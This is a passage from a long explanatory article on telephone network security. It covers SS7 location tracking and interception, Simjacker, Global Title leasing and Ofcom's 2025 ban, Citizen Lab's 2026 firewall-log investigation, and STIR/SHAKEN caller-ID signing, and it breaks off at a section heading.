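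Nohl believed that someone with enough antennas could automate the decryption and apply it to a whole city. In 2017, however, CSRIC considered mass eavesdropping or tracking through SS7 easy to detect in even the least sophisticated network, and thought the real abuses worked because they had few targets. Nohl's citywide attack would have required a great many key requests, which an operator would probably have noticed if it was looking for them, but in 2014 many operators were not. Vodafone began blocking such requests on its German network within two weeks of hearing from Nohl.

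Engel's slides also report that suspicious traffic fell by more than 80 percent when one German operator began refusing outside messages that only its own equipment had any reason to send. Some of that traffic came from badly configured equipment in other networks, and some came from businesses. A shipping company had been tracking its own vehicles, and a firm that sent security codes for banks had been checking whether customers' SIM cards had recently changed, a sensible precaution against fraud. These senders were not spying, but they had all come to depend on the operator not checking who they were. When the operator complained to the networks behind the remaining attacks, some "played dumb", in Engel's words, and others did not reply.

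By then, a case had already occurred in Ukraine. *Taking up the Gauntlet* (2014), an article by AdaptiveMobile, a telecom security firm that Enea now owns, describes a report by the Ukrainian telecom regulator. Over three days in April 2014, the operator MTS Ukraine received SS7 messages that altered the records of some of its subscribers. When these subscribers made calls, the calls went to a landline in St. Petersburg instead. Someone there could have forwarded the calls to the intended recipients and listened in, but the regulator did not establish that this happened.

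The regulator found that the messages had arrived over links belonging to MTS Russia, the Ukrainian company's parent. It then assigned responsibility by the senders' addresses, some of which belonged to MTS Russia and others to a company in Rostov. MTS Russia denied controlling the address in question. This is one side's account, published during a conflict between the two countries, but the larger problem is technical. The links identified only the last company to handle the messages, and the senders' addresses were unverified. This weakness had let the messages in, and it also made it very hard to prove who had sent them.

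### One careless member among a thousand

Engel wrote that telephone companies and roaming hubs sold access to SS7 for a few hundred euros a month. Motherboard's *We Were Warned About Flaws in the Mobile Data Backbone for Years* (2017) reports that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung put the price at about 1,000 euros. But Wired's *Fixing the Cell Network Flaw That Lets Hackers Drain Bank Accounts* (2017) mentions a few million dollars on the underground spyware market, and AdaptiveMobile stressed in 2014 that getting in took considerable expertise. The lower prices are probably for a bare connection and the highest for a working means of spying. A government or a surveillance company could afford even the highest price.

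A little arithmetic shows why the size of the membership matters. Suppose that each member has a 0.1% chance of letting an abuser in over some period, and that each member's failure is independent of the others'. The 0.1% is made up for the sake of the example. A given member then keeps abusers out with probability 0.999. The chance that all *n* members do so is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one lets an abuser in is

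1 − 0.999^*n*

This comes to about 2% for 20 members and about 63% for 1,000, even if no member becomes more careless. In a network where any member can send requests about any other member's subscribers, one member's failure may expose the subscribers of all the others.

It is doubtful that operators fail independently. They share equipment suppliers, interconnect providers and sometimes owners, so a single fault can expose several of them together. If each operator's own chance of failing stays at 0.1%, this clustering makes it less likely that at least one fails in a given period, because the failures are concentrated in fewer periods. But when failures do occur, attackers can get in through several operators at once.

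The assumption also ignores that abusers can search for a member that will let them in. Enea's *Tracking the Trackers* describes tracking systems that AdaptiveMobile watched in 2015 and 2016. The largest had access to SS7 from nearly every continent. Its hosts tended to be operators in smaller countries, where access may be easier to get. In one case it sent requests about subscribers from several countries within three minutes. The operators whose addresses it used may not have known. When abusers can search like this, the least secure member matters more than the average one. If 998 members were perfectly safe and the other two each had a 50% chance of letting an abuser in, the average would still be 0.1%, but the chance of at least one failure would be 75%.

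Some failures are deliberate. The German operator in Engel's account believed that the remaining attacks came from governments or from the other operators themselves. A state can order an operator on its territory to cooperate, and the state then decides whether attacks come from that operator.

### The German bank thefts

Engel's 2014 slides described a hypothetical theft in which a bank texts its customer a code to approve a transfer, an attacker diverts the text, and the money goes to the attacker's account. Thieves did this in Germany in January 2017. They first used fake messages to trick bank customers into giving up their user names, passwords and telephone numbers. They then had the customers' texts diverted, received the codes and emptied the accounts. According to Finextra's *Hackers exploit SS7 telco flaw to raid German bank accounts*, the customers' operator, O2, told the Süddeutsche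 Zeitung that the attack came "from a network of a foreign mobile network operator".

The banks had checked two things, a password and possession of a phone. But the second check worked only if the code went to the right phone, which depended on the conduct of every company connected to SS7. The banks had no say in who those companies were. NIST had stopped recommending text messages for authentication the year before. Customers could do little either, since, as EFF points out, users have no way to detect SS7 abuse against them.

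CSRIC finished its report in March 2017, after the thefts but before the public heard of them in May. It found "reported evidence" of attacks on American carriers through SS7, but didn't say how many or against whom. It also explained why the industry had been slow to respond. Operators were reluctant to report incidents for fear of punishment, and without reports their security staff could not justify the expense, so managers kept regarding the threat as "theoretical and academic". Only a handful of people in the world were experts in securing the connections between operators, because a closed network had never needed many.

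The council's main conclusion about trust, which is close to Ericsson's in 2000, is that a message is trustworthy only if every node that carried it is. CSRIC also advised operators to assume that landlines were vulnerable, although no researcher had yet demonstrated such attacks on them. This warning applies to fixed lines like the one Jarzombek had told the Post he used for really confidential conversations.

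Carriers responded faster to theft than they had to spying. Nohl told Wired that the thefts were the first "non-ignorable evidence" of abuse, since a company could keep quiet about surveillance but had to act when customers lost money. By May 8, 2017, only one German carrier was still vulnerable to the attack, according to the security company G DATA (2017). The others had evidently been able to block it for some time.

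### A text message that the SIM card carried out

As operators began to refuse improper SS7 requests, at least one surveillance company found another way in, similar to the blue box. A SIM card identifies a phone to the network, but it is also a small computer that can run programs. Operators manage these programs by sending the card a special kind of text message that the phone doesn't display. One such program, the S@T Browser, let customers check their account balance, for example. By 2019 newer technology had mostly replaced it, but it was still on many cards.

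AdaptiveMobile announced in September 2019 that someone had been sending commands to this program for at least two years, in an attack the company called Simjacker. A message made the SIM card get the phone's location and model from the handset and text them to the attacker, with no sign on the screen. AdaptiveMobile Security's *Simjacker SMS* (2019) traces the weakness to an apparent oversight in the program's specification, which recommended security levels for other kinds of command but none for the kind the attackers used. In practice, cards ran these commands without authenticating their source.

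This attack exploited the in-band fault again, using text messages instead of tones. An attacker needed only a cheap modem and a telephone number, not a connection to SS7. Unlike the switches of the 1960s, SIM cards could already require cryptographic proof of who had sent a command, but this protection was turned off on the vulnerable cards. The operators could have fixed the fault without building a separate network, because commands can share a channel with other people's messages if the receiver checks who sent each command.

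Press reports exaggerated its reach. Commsrisk, a news site about the telecom business, wrote that a billion users were potentially at risk. The number comes from Enea's *Simjacker* (2019), AdaptiveMobile's first announcement, where it is the combined population of the 30 or so countries where at least one operator used the program. Most people in those countries may well have had SIM cards without it. A month later AdaptiveMobile counted 61 operators in 29 countries and conservatively estimated the number of vulnerable cards in the "mid to high hundreds of millions".

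Some independent evidence supports this lower figure. SRLabs, Nohl's company, found that 5.6 percent of about 800 SIM cards measured since 2013 were vulnerable. If the same share held for the 7.46 billion mobile subscribers that CSRIC cites for 2016, roughly 420 million cards would be vulnerable, near the bottom of AdaptiveMobile's range. Volunteers had contributed many of the cards, so the sample was not random and the agreement may be partly luck. None of the most recent cards that SRLabs tested was vulnerable. CERT-EU (2019), the security team of the European Union's institutions, called the program outdated and noted that at least three providers operating in several EU countries said they did not use it.

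Far fewer people were targets. In a conference presentation, AdaptiveMobile's chief technology officer, Cathal Mc Daid (2019), estimated that the attackers had located tens of thousands of people over one to two years, mostly in Mexico, with some in Colombia and Peru. In one 31-day period, the attackers tried to send more than 25,000 messages to more than 1,500 subscribers. They targeted almost half of these people only once, but a few more than a thousand times. Mc Daid cautioned that the estimate of vulnerable cards did not measure risk, because an operator could stop such messages before they reached the card.

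AdaptiveMobile believed the sender was a private company working for governments, but did not name it, saying that publishing the evidence would reveal too much about how it detected the attacks. The sender also had extensive access to SS7, and used it when the text messages failed. AdaptiveMobile thought that Simjacker replaced abilities attackers had lost when operators began to secure their signaling, and that it let attackers keep their SS7 connections hidden and reserve them for more difficult targets.

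SIMs still carry programs, even as these cards disappear. Valeriani, Festa and colleagues (2026) warn that a company can install such programs on many phones through the ordinary activation process for eSIMs, which customers download instead of inserting a card. They also warn that an eSIM user who suspects an attack has no card to remove.

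## 2014 to 2026: Operators try to repair a network built on trust

Operators could not simply replace SS7 after the disclosures of 2014, because hundreds of them needed it to reach each other's customers and none could change it alone. In 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought it "impractical to expect a change in the standard", in a passage that the telecom regulator Ofcom reprinted in its policy statement *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025). Most repairs since then have been attempts to filter what arrives over SS7, make newer protocols more secure, or limit who can send messages.

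### Filtering at the border

Engineers call the filter a signaling firewall. It sits where one operator's network connects to others and blocks or admits incoming messages. The GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators, publishes guidelines that describe abnormal traffic and recommend settings.

The easiest rules cover requests that many networks answered too readily in 2014. A firewall can block outside requests of a kind that only the operator's own equipment should send, and requests about Lena from a network that isn't serving her.

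When a foreign network reports that Lena has just arrived, a firewall can check whether the trip is plausible. A report that she is in Bangkok must be false if she made a call in Berlin ten minutes ago, but it could be true if her phone has been off since yesterday. An operator that wrongly rejects it cuts off a paying customer abroad. Ofcom points out that some abuse relies on types of message that legitimate services also need, so a firewall can't block them outright. Attackers also spread their requests over addresses in several networks to make each sender look less suspicious.

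Unlike the cryptographic scheme that 3GPP specified in 2001, a firewall is useful to the first operator that installs one. But it mainly protects that operator's customers while they are on its own network. When Lena is in Paris, the French network also stores which cell she is in, and a query sent directly to that network doesn't pass through the German firewall.

Operators bought SS7 firewalls after the first public reports of tracking, and later added firewalls for 4G. *Bad Connection*, an April 2026 investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, cites industry surveys that found operators were slow to deploy firewalls and had limited protection against attacks that combine 3G and 4G signaling. Under a British government code, large and medium-sized operators should now treat incoming signaling as untrusted. The deadlines for the necessary measures run from March 2024 to March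 2028, more than thirteen years after Engel and Nohl spoke in Hamburg.

### Security that operators left off

4G gave engineers a chance to redesign signaling. Diameter, the protocol 4G networks use for roaming, supports encryption and lets networks authenticate each other. According to Citizen Lab, operators have largely failed to use these features and still trust their peers much as they did on SS7. A customer's phone works abroad whether or not the features are on, so neither the customer nor the operator notices when they are off.

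Switching them on would also have given only limited protection. A Diameter message usually passes through one or more interconnect providers, and ordinary link encryption protects each step of that path separately. With this hop-by-hop authentication, Lena's operator would still have to take the original sender's identity on trust, however strong the encryption on each link. The GSMA's guidance also includes an end-to-end method, but it works only if the operators at both ends adopt it.

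Interconnect providers could at least reject messages with contradictory sender information. A Diameter message identifies both the machine that sent it and the network that machine belongs to. Citizen Lab traced one tracking request that listed a Thai operator's machine but a Chinese operator's network, and a large interconnect provider had passed it on.

The 5G standards, as written, are much better. Each operator places a gateway, called a Security Edge Protection Proxy, at the edge of its network. The gateways of two roaming partners authenticate each other with certificates before they exchange signaling. If a company in between has to alter a message, it signs its changes so that the receiving gateway can distinguish them from what the original operator wrote. This is close to the end-to-end authentication that SS7 never had.

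So far it seems to protect little of the traffic between countries, since Citizen Lab writes that most international roaming on 5G still uses Diameter. Many operators launched 5G by attaching new radio equipment to their 4G core network, so a phone can display a 5G symbol while its operator still uses Diameter to exchange signaling with foreign networks. Even two operators with working gateways learn only which company sent a request, not whether it had a good reason to send it or was sending it for somebody else.

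### Renting an operator's name

SS7 messages between networks carry Global Titles, which look like ordinary telephone numbers and identify the sender and the receiver. British operators create Global Titles from mobile numbers that Ofcom allocates, and reserve those numbers for signaling. In Global Title leasing, an operator lets another company use one of these numbers, usually for a fee.

Many of the companies that lease Global Titles have ordinary businesses. Some sell mobile service over another operator's antennas or connect vehicles and meters. Others send appointment reminders and login codes, or tell banks whether a customer's SIM card has recently changed. Security firms lease them to test operators' defenses with permission.

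But suppose a surveillance company leases a number from a British operator and asks Lena's German operator where she is. The request carries the British operator's number. The German operator has a contract with the British one, considers it respectable and has never heard of the surveillance company. If the surveillance company connects through a carrier of its own choosing, the British operator never sees the request. The British operator may not know who is using its number, because some lessees sublet.

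In the terms Lampson and colleagues used, the British operator has authorized the surveillance company to "speak for" it. Leasing is harder to deal with than forgery because this authorization is genuine. Digital signatures would not have solved the problem, because an operator willing to rent out its number could also have rented out the use of its signing key, and the German operator would have found every signature valid.

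Ofcom cites several press investigations into how lessees used Global Titles. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2020 that a surveillance company had leased Global Titles from two operators in the Channel Islands. Someone used these and other Global Titles to try to find Princess Latifa as she fled her father, the ruler of Dubai. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that someone used leased Global Titles to get location data from a Mexican journalist's phone the day before the journalist was murdered, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the killers had the data.

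In March 2023 the GSMA published a code of conduct on leasing Global Titles. It strongly recommends that members not lease them. Members that continue should investigate each lessee and its stated purpose, and tell other operators who the lessee is. They should also carry the lessee's traffic through their own network, where they can limit it to the message types that purpose requires. They should keep records, cooperate when another operator complains, and end the lease if the lessee has lied. The code also makes the operator responsible for whatever the lessee sends.

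If operators had followed this sensible list, the German operator could at least have found out who was asking about Lena. But the code was voluntary. By February 2025 no operator involved in leasing had publicly signed it. Seven GSMA members had declared themselves "supporters" and said they leased only in ways the code permits, if at all. When Ofcom questioned seven operators that did lease, four had implemented none of the code, two had implemented parts of it, and one was still working on it.

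### Ofcom's ban

Ofcom also commissioned Enea, whose subsidiary had discovered Simjacker, to study how much abuse came from numbers with Britain's +44 country code. Using data from its firewalls on networks around the world, Enea linked thousands of +44 Global Titles to malicious signaling between January 2020 and February 2024. On Enea's score for the severity of threats, +44 ranked sixth among all country codes, and no other G7 country was in the top ten. Enea sells signaling firewalls, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious, and its scoring formula is secret. The National Cyber Security Centre separately told Ofcom that people had used +44 Global Titles to track phones and intercept login codes.

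Enea gave 64 examples of individual Global Titles or groups of them, and Ofcom compared these with its own records. About 40 percent came from operators that Ofcom knew to be leasing. Another 30 percent or so belonged to four operators that had told Ofcom they did not lease. These four were either leasing after all or sending the malicious messages themselves.

The remaining quarter came from numbers that nobody held because Ofcom had withdrawn them, for instance after an operator went out of business. Networks abroad could evidently receive messages from a defunct British operator's numbers, although checking an up-to-date list of numbers would have exposed the sender.

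The four operators with the most lessees all appeared in Enea's evidence, including one that seemed to have the most thorough checks of any operator in the survey. Ofcom took this as a sign that even a careful operator has trouble detecting abuse by a lessee, since some abuse looks exactly like the service the lessee said it would provide. Ofcom also found that competition doesn't give operators enough incentive to prevent abuse, because the operator receives the rent while the harm falls on other operators' customers, often in another country.

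Ofcom therefore banned new leases from April 22, 2025, and required existing ones to end by April 22, 2026. It allowed until October 22, 2026 for two kinds of migration, involving companies that resell mobile service and companies that connect devices, because these were technically difficult and it had no evidence that anyone had misused the numbers involved. Ofcom acted under its authority over telephone numbers rather than under the network security rules, which mostly require operators to protect themselves against incoming messages.

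Stephen Ornadel had chaired 59 meetings of the GSMA's task force on leasing. Writing in a personal capacity in Commsrisk's *UK Regulator Becomes International Evangelist on Global Title Leasing*, he called the lack of signatories to the GSMA's code disappointing and said operators "may regret the failure to self-regulate". He thought the code might even have helped Ofcom justify stricter rules than a trade association could have agreed on. Ofcom had refused most requests for exemptions, including one for lessees whose traffic passes through the operator's own network, an arrangement the GSMA's code had treated as the safe way to lease.

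The ban has two large gaps, the first of which is geographical. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man share the +44 code but have their own regulators, and Ofcom's rules don't apply to their operators. Guernsey's regulator proposed its own ban in January 2025. Jersey barred new leases from March 1, 2026, but lets existing ones run until May 1, 2027, according to Channel Eye's *Jersey regulator tightens telecom rules to prevent fraud involving Global Titles* (2026). Commsrisk's *Investigation Shows Telcos in Israel, UK and Jersey Enable Spying on Phones* (2026) criticized other countries for not copying the British restrictions. A surveillance company that loses a British number can look for one in another country. The replacement may be less useful, because foreign operators tended to trust +44 numbers and lessees were paying partly for that trust.

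The second gap is technical. Global Titles belong to SS7, and Ofcom's statement does not cover Diameter, which identifies senders in another way.

There is little public evidence yet of what the ban has achieved. The final deadline passed only in October 2026. A drop in malicious messages from +44 numbers would not by itself show that fewer people were being tracked, because the same companies could have moved to other countries' numbers or to Diameter.

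### American action

The United States has relied more on its carriers. In March 2024 the FCC asked for comments on how well carriers were preventing location tracking through SS7 and Diameter, including through leased Global Titles. In January 2025 it ruled more broadly that an existing law requires carriers to secure their networks. The FCC rescinded that ruling on November 20, 2025, as PolicyRisk's *FCC Cancels Cybersecurity Rule That Never Existed Anyway* recounts. In doing so, the FCC cited measures that carriers had agreed to take that year after discussions with the agency.

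The ruling was about network security in general, and the FCC has described its work with carriers as a response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into telecom companies. A carrier could do everything necessary to keep such intruders out and still answer a false roaming request. Like the GSMA's code, the FCC's choice depends on companies keeping promises, but the FCC, unlike the GSMA, can return to binding rules if they don't.

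### What the firewall logs recorded

Citizen Lab's 2023 report *Finding You* had already described how companies leased Global Titles, and it identified particular addresses that often sent tracking requests. The 2026 investigation began in late 2024, after Cellusys, a signaling firewall maker, shared unusual entries from its logs.

A firewall log mainly records the origin given in each message, which an attacker would falsify. Citizen Lab therefore looked for groups of suspicious requests that arrived close together and concerned the same phone, and compared their technical quirks to see which ones probably came from the same system. Then it checked the claimed senders against records the attacker did not write, such as routing data from the private network between operators and the filings in which operators tell each other which interconnect providers they use.

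For ten SS7 addresses that appeared in the attacks, Citizen Lab compared the provider listed in the operator's filing with the one that delivered the messages. Five did not match, which suggests that someone other than the operator put those messages into the network. The five matches are harder to interpret, because a message from someone leasing the address could also take the operator's normal route.

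In the first case, on November 25, 2024, somebody tried for just under four hours to locate the phone of a company executive, a customer of an operator in the Middle East. The attacker used eleven operator identities from nine countries and switched back and forth between SS7 and Diameter, apparently looking for a sender that the firewall would trust. The firewall blocked the first attempts. Citizen Lab says the next several rounds also failed, and it does not report that any request that day returned a location. It connects the same actor to more than 500 tracking attempts since November 2022, against phones in Europe, Asia and Africa.

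A second actor tried to locate another phone in February 2025. It combined requests over both protocols with a Simjacker-style command to the SIM card, and the firewall blocked these as well. Citizen Lab found more than 15,700 tracking attempts since October 2022 from the group of operator identities that this actor used. Its breakdown by period is more revealing than the total:

| Protocol | October 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
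|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS7 | 103 | 9,939 | 218 | 91 |
| Diameter | 109 | 697 | 392 | 2,622 |

These figures add up to only about 14,200. The columns seem to leave out the end of 2022 and anything from 2026, which may explain the difference. In 2023, 93 percent of the attempts used SS7, but by 2025, 97 percent used Diameter. The fall in SS7 attempts came a year before Ofcom's ban, so the ban can't have caused it. Better firewalls or the publicity that phone tracking received in 2023 might have caused it, or the actor may have moved its SS7 traffic to identities that Citizen Lab was not following. A rule about Global Titles would have had little effect on the attempts recorded in 2025.

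One of the addresses used in February 2025 was a Swedish Global Title that Citizen Lab had already identified in the 2023 report. It stayed in use after that exposure and was the source of more than 1,700 further attacks between October 2023 and April 2025. Over 92 percent of its traffic was linked to location tracking. If the table includes this address, as it should, its use fell sharply after 2023. The whole group sent only 309 SS7 requests in the next two years, so at least about 1,390 of the attacks must have come in the last three months of 2023.

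The totals count attempts, and a single target can account for dozens in one afternoon. They also come from networks that had a firewall to record them. Tracking is most likely to succeed in networks without one, which may have no logs to examine. The study is therefore good evidence that this activity went on for years, but not of how often it worked or how many people it affected.

### What the operators replied

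Citizen Lab thinks the attacker is likely a commercial surveillance firm working for states, but it doesn't name a company or government. It found links between the second actor and a Swiss telecom company, but could not rule out that somebody had faked them. It cautions that an operator's address in an attack doesn't mean the operator took part, because the attacker may have leased the address or written it into the message.

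Three operators repeatedly appeared as the points where Diameter requests entered the network that connects operators. Citizen Lab's director, Deibert (2026), wrote to the three on April 17, 2026, and gave them five days to reply.

Nagar (2026) replied for Israel's 019 Mobile in *Questions regarding Citizen Lab Report*, writing that neither the company nor the larger operator that handles its roaming recognized the machine names. The larger operator had also said its systems would have rejected such messages. Nagar asked for more data. Citizen Lab published the reply and said it did not change the report's conclusions.

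Sure, a Channel Islands company, had bought the second operator, Airtel Jersey, in late 2024. In the letter *Enquiry regarding Diameter protocol signalling* (2026), Sure's chief executive confirmed that the company leases signaling services to a few specialist providers for purposes such as fraud detection and login codes. The chief executive added that Sure does not lease access "directly or knowingly" for tracking people and that it was investigating. The third operator, Tango Networks UK, had not answered when the report came out.

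The strength of the evidence differs among the three. Tango's machine name was listed in the private directory that operators use to find each other, so it was a real name under Tango's control. 019 Mobile's network name was missing from that directory. Citizen Lab suggests that somebody may have hidden it on purpose and shows that 019 Mobile's equipment was reachable by another route. But the name would also be missing if an attacker had made it up, which would fit Nagar's account. Sure's answer and Citizen Lab's findings could easily both be true, because "directly or knowingly" does not cover what a specialist provider's own customers do.

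The Ukrainian regulator was in a similar position in 2014, with a list of addresses and operators that denied responsibility. Citizen Lab had far better records but still could not identify who sent the requests.

### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is that authentication helps little until other operators adopt it too. Bell had the same difficulty with CCIS, but it owned most of the switches and could convert them year by year. Nobody owns both ends of a roaming connection, and over a thousand operators would have to convert.

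Suppose that a share *p* of operators adopts a form of authentication that works only between two adopters, and that every operator exchanges the same amount of signaling with every other. The share of traffic with authentication at both ends is then about

*p* × *p* = *p*²

If 30 percent of operators adopt it, it covers 9 percent of the traffic, and at 70 percent adoption it covers 49 percent. Even these figures overstate the protection, because an attacker can imitate one of the remaining 30 percent of operators until the adopters refuse unauthenticated messages. 3GPP's 2001 scheme posed the same dilemma.

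This helps explain why firewalls spread further than Diameter's authentication. An operator that buys a firewall benefits immediately. It also explains why Ofcom, which acknowledged that action in one country could not stop the abuse, treated its ban partly as an example for other regulators.

The second obstacle is compatibility. British operators have promised to stop offering 2G and 3G service by 2033, but they will still need SS7 after that for customers who travel to countries with older networks. Networks also commonly register a phone on 2G or 3G and on 4G at the same time, so that a call can continue when the 4G signal disappears. An attacker can therefore use SS7 to locate someone who isn't using the older network. Both actors described by Citizen Lab exploited this kind of overlap, switching protocols when one failed. An operator that secures Diameter but neglects SS7 leaves its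 customers exposed to attackers who try both.

Finally, the victims can't see the attack. A phone displays nothing when a foreign network requests its location, so its owner has no reason to complain or switch to a more careful operator. An operator that spends money on protection therefore can't expect to win customers by it. The German bank thefts were an exception because people noticed their missing money.

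Researchers and voters have trouble seeing it too. Citizen Lab needed data from several private companies, and Ofcom removed the names of the operators and suspected attackers from its published evidence. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an unclassified 2022 expert report on weaknesses in American carriers' use of SS7 and Diameter, with recommended fixes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had to sue for the report and received it with parts blacked out. The fight took two years, according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Releases CISA Report Confirming Critical Vulnerabilities in U.S. Telecom Networks* (2026).

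## 2019 to 2026: Telephone companies sign the caller's number

People can't tell when a foreign network looks up their phone's location, but they notice when a stranger calls claiming to be their bank. Americans receive more than a dozen robocalls a month on average, according to the FCC (2025). In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to add cryptographic signatures to calls, a kind of protection that operators had never agreed on for SS7.

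### A number the caller could choose

Caller ID is the number a telephone displays when it rings. The telephone company where a call starts sends this number along with the call, and for business customers it often copies whatever number the customer's equipment supplies. This is useful to a hospital with hundreds of outgoing lines, which may want all of them to show its main number so that patients recognize it and can call back. But the same equipment can also supply a bank's number. The company at the other end had no way to check, so the calling number was a self-asserted identity.

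Caller ID spoofing means displaying a number that isn't the caller's own. It became a large problem with robocalls, in which a machine dials the number or plays a recorded or artificial voice. Some robocalls are legal and welcome, such as a pharmacy's reminder, but fraudulent callers used spoofing to look like someone the victim trusted and to avoid blocking. According to *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020), apps that block known nuisance numbers tended to work poorly because callers could keep changing the number they displayed.

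### What the company signs

The American remedy is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR, written by internet standards engineers, defines a signed token that travels with a call. SHAKEN, written by telephone industry groups, sets out how companies should use the token.

Suppose a pharmacy in Ohio calls Walter in Oregon. The pharmacy's telephone company creates a token containing the pharmacy's number, Walter's number, the time, and a letter indicating how much the company knows about the caller. It signs the token with a secret key. Walter's company looks up the matching certificate and checks that the signature is valid and the details fit the call. The check fails if a relay company changes the pharmacy's number on the way. It also fails if someone copies the token onto a call to a different person or reuses it the next week, because the token contains Walter's number and the time.

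The letters have precise meanings, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a long set of proposed rules, spells out:

| Level | Has the company identified its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | The company assigned the number to the customer itself |
| B | Yes | No | The customer got the number from another company |
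| C | No | No | The call has arrived from abroad |

This is end-to-end authentication between the first telephone company and the last, and it does not include the caller. In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, the pharmacy's company says that the pharmacy may use this number. The signature proves that the company made this claim. The claim's accuracy depends on how carefully the company checked, and the standard lets each company decide what counts as a right to use a number. None of the levels covers the purpose of the call, so a swindler who rents a number legitimately still qualifies for an A.

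A signature would mean little if anyone could get a certificate, so an industry-run Governance Authority sets the conditions for getting one. An administrator admits companies that meet them, and 11 approved certification authorities issue the certificates. Certificates expire, so a company has to keep proving that it qualifies. To qualify, it needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code, and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. The FCC now acknowledges that none of these requirements establishes whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

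### From the TRACED Act to August 2026

The TRACED Act of 2019 called for "the speedy implementation" of the system, as quoted in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026). The FCC gave companies until June 30, 2021 to start signing. Canada's deadline was November 2021, according to *Robocalls* (2026), a study of fraud in international calls.

The FCC later extended the duty to sign calls to gateway companies, which bring foreign calls into the country, in 2022, and to the first relay to receive an unsigned call in 2023. Since September 18, 2025, companies have had to sign with their own certificates (Federal Register, 2025). Until then a company could have its calls signed with somebody else's certificate, so the signature might identify the wrong business. More than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900.

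The latest monthly figures are in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall software, and its data come from hundreds of telephone companies that use it. In August 54.8 percent of calls reached them with a signature, the highest share it has recorded:

| | Share of all calls | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
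| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| All calls, signed or not | 100% | 3.2% |

The three levels add up to only 47.5 percent, and TransNexus doesn't account for the other signed calls. Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how many robocalls are signed. A-level robocalls make up about 0.54 percent of all calls, B-level ones 0.22 percent and C-level ones 0.62 percent. Signed robocalls are therefore about 1.4 percent of all calls, or some 43 percent of robocalls. About 17 percent of robocalls are signed at level A.

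A call with a C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A, so the letter helps software that weighs many signs before it labels a call as spam. It helps Walter much less, because he has to decide about a single call.

### Signatures lost on the way

The token travels in the messages that set up calls on internet protocol (IP) networks. Many telephone companies still connect to each other over older circuits, often with SS7 signaling, which can't carry the token. Even a call that starts and ends on modern equipment loses its signature if it crosses one of these circuits. A later company can sign the call again, but only with a C, because it doesn't know the caller.

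Even a modest number of old circuits can strip the signatures from many calls. If each connection between companies had an 80 percent chance of being modern, a call that crossed three of them would keep its signature only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). The largest carriers have mostly modernized their connections to each other. TNS (2026), a company that analyzes call traffic, found that 85 percent of calls between them carried a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5 percent of calls between smaller carriers.

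For a while, the share of calls arriving with a signature fell, from 49 percent in October 2024 to 38 percent in September 2025, according to figures TransNexus gave the FCC. More companies were signing calls during this period, so the signatures were probably disappearing in transit. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some telephone companies were deliberately sending calls over old circuits to hide their identity. ACA International, a debt collectors' trade group, made a similar accusation to the FCC. This is hard to prove because companies also choose old circuits when they are cheaper.

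The FCC had told companies with older equipment to upgrade it or work on another method of authenticating calls. As *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out, it did not specify a method. In April 2025 it proposed requiring companies to adopt one. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a leading candidate, which sends the token separately over the internet while the call crosses the old circuit. This separate channel would carry proof of who sent the signaling, whereas Bell's data link carried the signaling itself.

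In May 2026 the FCC went further and proposed to ban companies from deliberately using an old circuit when a modern one is available. Companies would also have to block unsigned calls that reach them over direct IP connections, except emergency calls and calls that gateways receive from abroad. The FCC recognized that a dishonest company might stop offering modern connections altogether, because calls from older circuits would not be blocked.

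### What an A is worth

Critics of STIR/SHAKEN complain that companies give an A to callers who have no right to the number. A separate complaint, easily confused with the first, is that an accurate A does nothing to stop a fraudulent call.

The best-known false signatures came from Lingo Telecom, which gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that displayed a spoofed number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers the customer was entitled to use. The signatures were cryptographically valid, so a receiving company that checked them would have found nothing wrong.

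Lingo was not an isolated case. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Including the B's weakens that result, because a company that gives a B hasn't vouched for the number. TNS has better evidence. It looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Nobody can have a right to an invalid number, so every A on such a call is wrong. Certain top carriers had given an A to about 8 percent of these calls, and other carriers had given one to 57 percent.

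Some of these errors come from ignorance. A company that sells service through a chain of resellers may know nothing about the person who makes the call. Operators that lease out Global Titles have a similar problem when their lessees sublet. But companies also earn money from the calls they carry, and a strict check can lose them a customer. Giving an A makes a dubious customer's calls look better and costs the company nothing. TransNexus found that in August 2026, 71 percent of calls had an A among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic.

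The second complaint predates the signing requirement. In 2020 *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* doubted that signatures would help much against scammers abroad or scams that need no spoofing. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) said that robocallers were getting around its protections through internet telephone companies with access to real numbers, and it tightened the conditions for such access. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from obtaining American numbers directly.

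Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A. TransNexus's figure of about 17 percent is for robocalls, many of which are legal, and many illegal calls may not count as robocalls. Numeracle's figure also includes both false As and accurate ones on fraudulent calls, and better checks on numbers would reduce only the false ones.

A low letter can also hurt honest callers. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people who use sign language, told the FCC that its telephone provider planned to give its users' calls a C. Convo feared that other companies would then block those calls or label them as spam.

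### Catching the companies behind the calls

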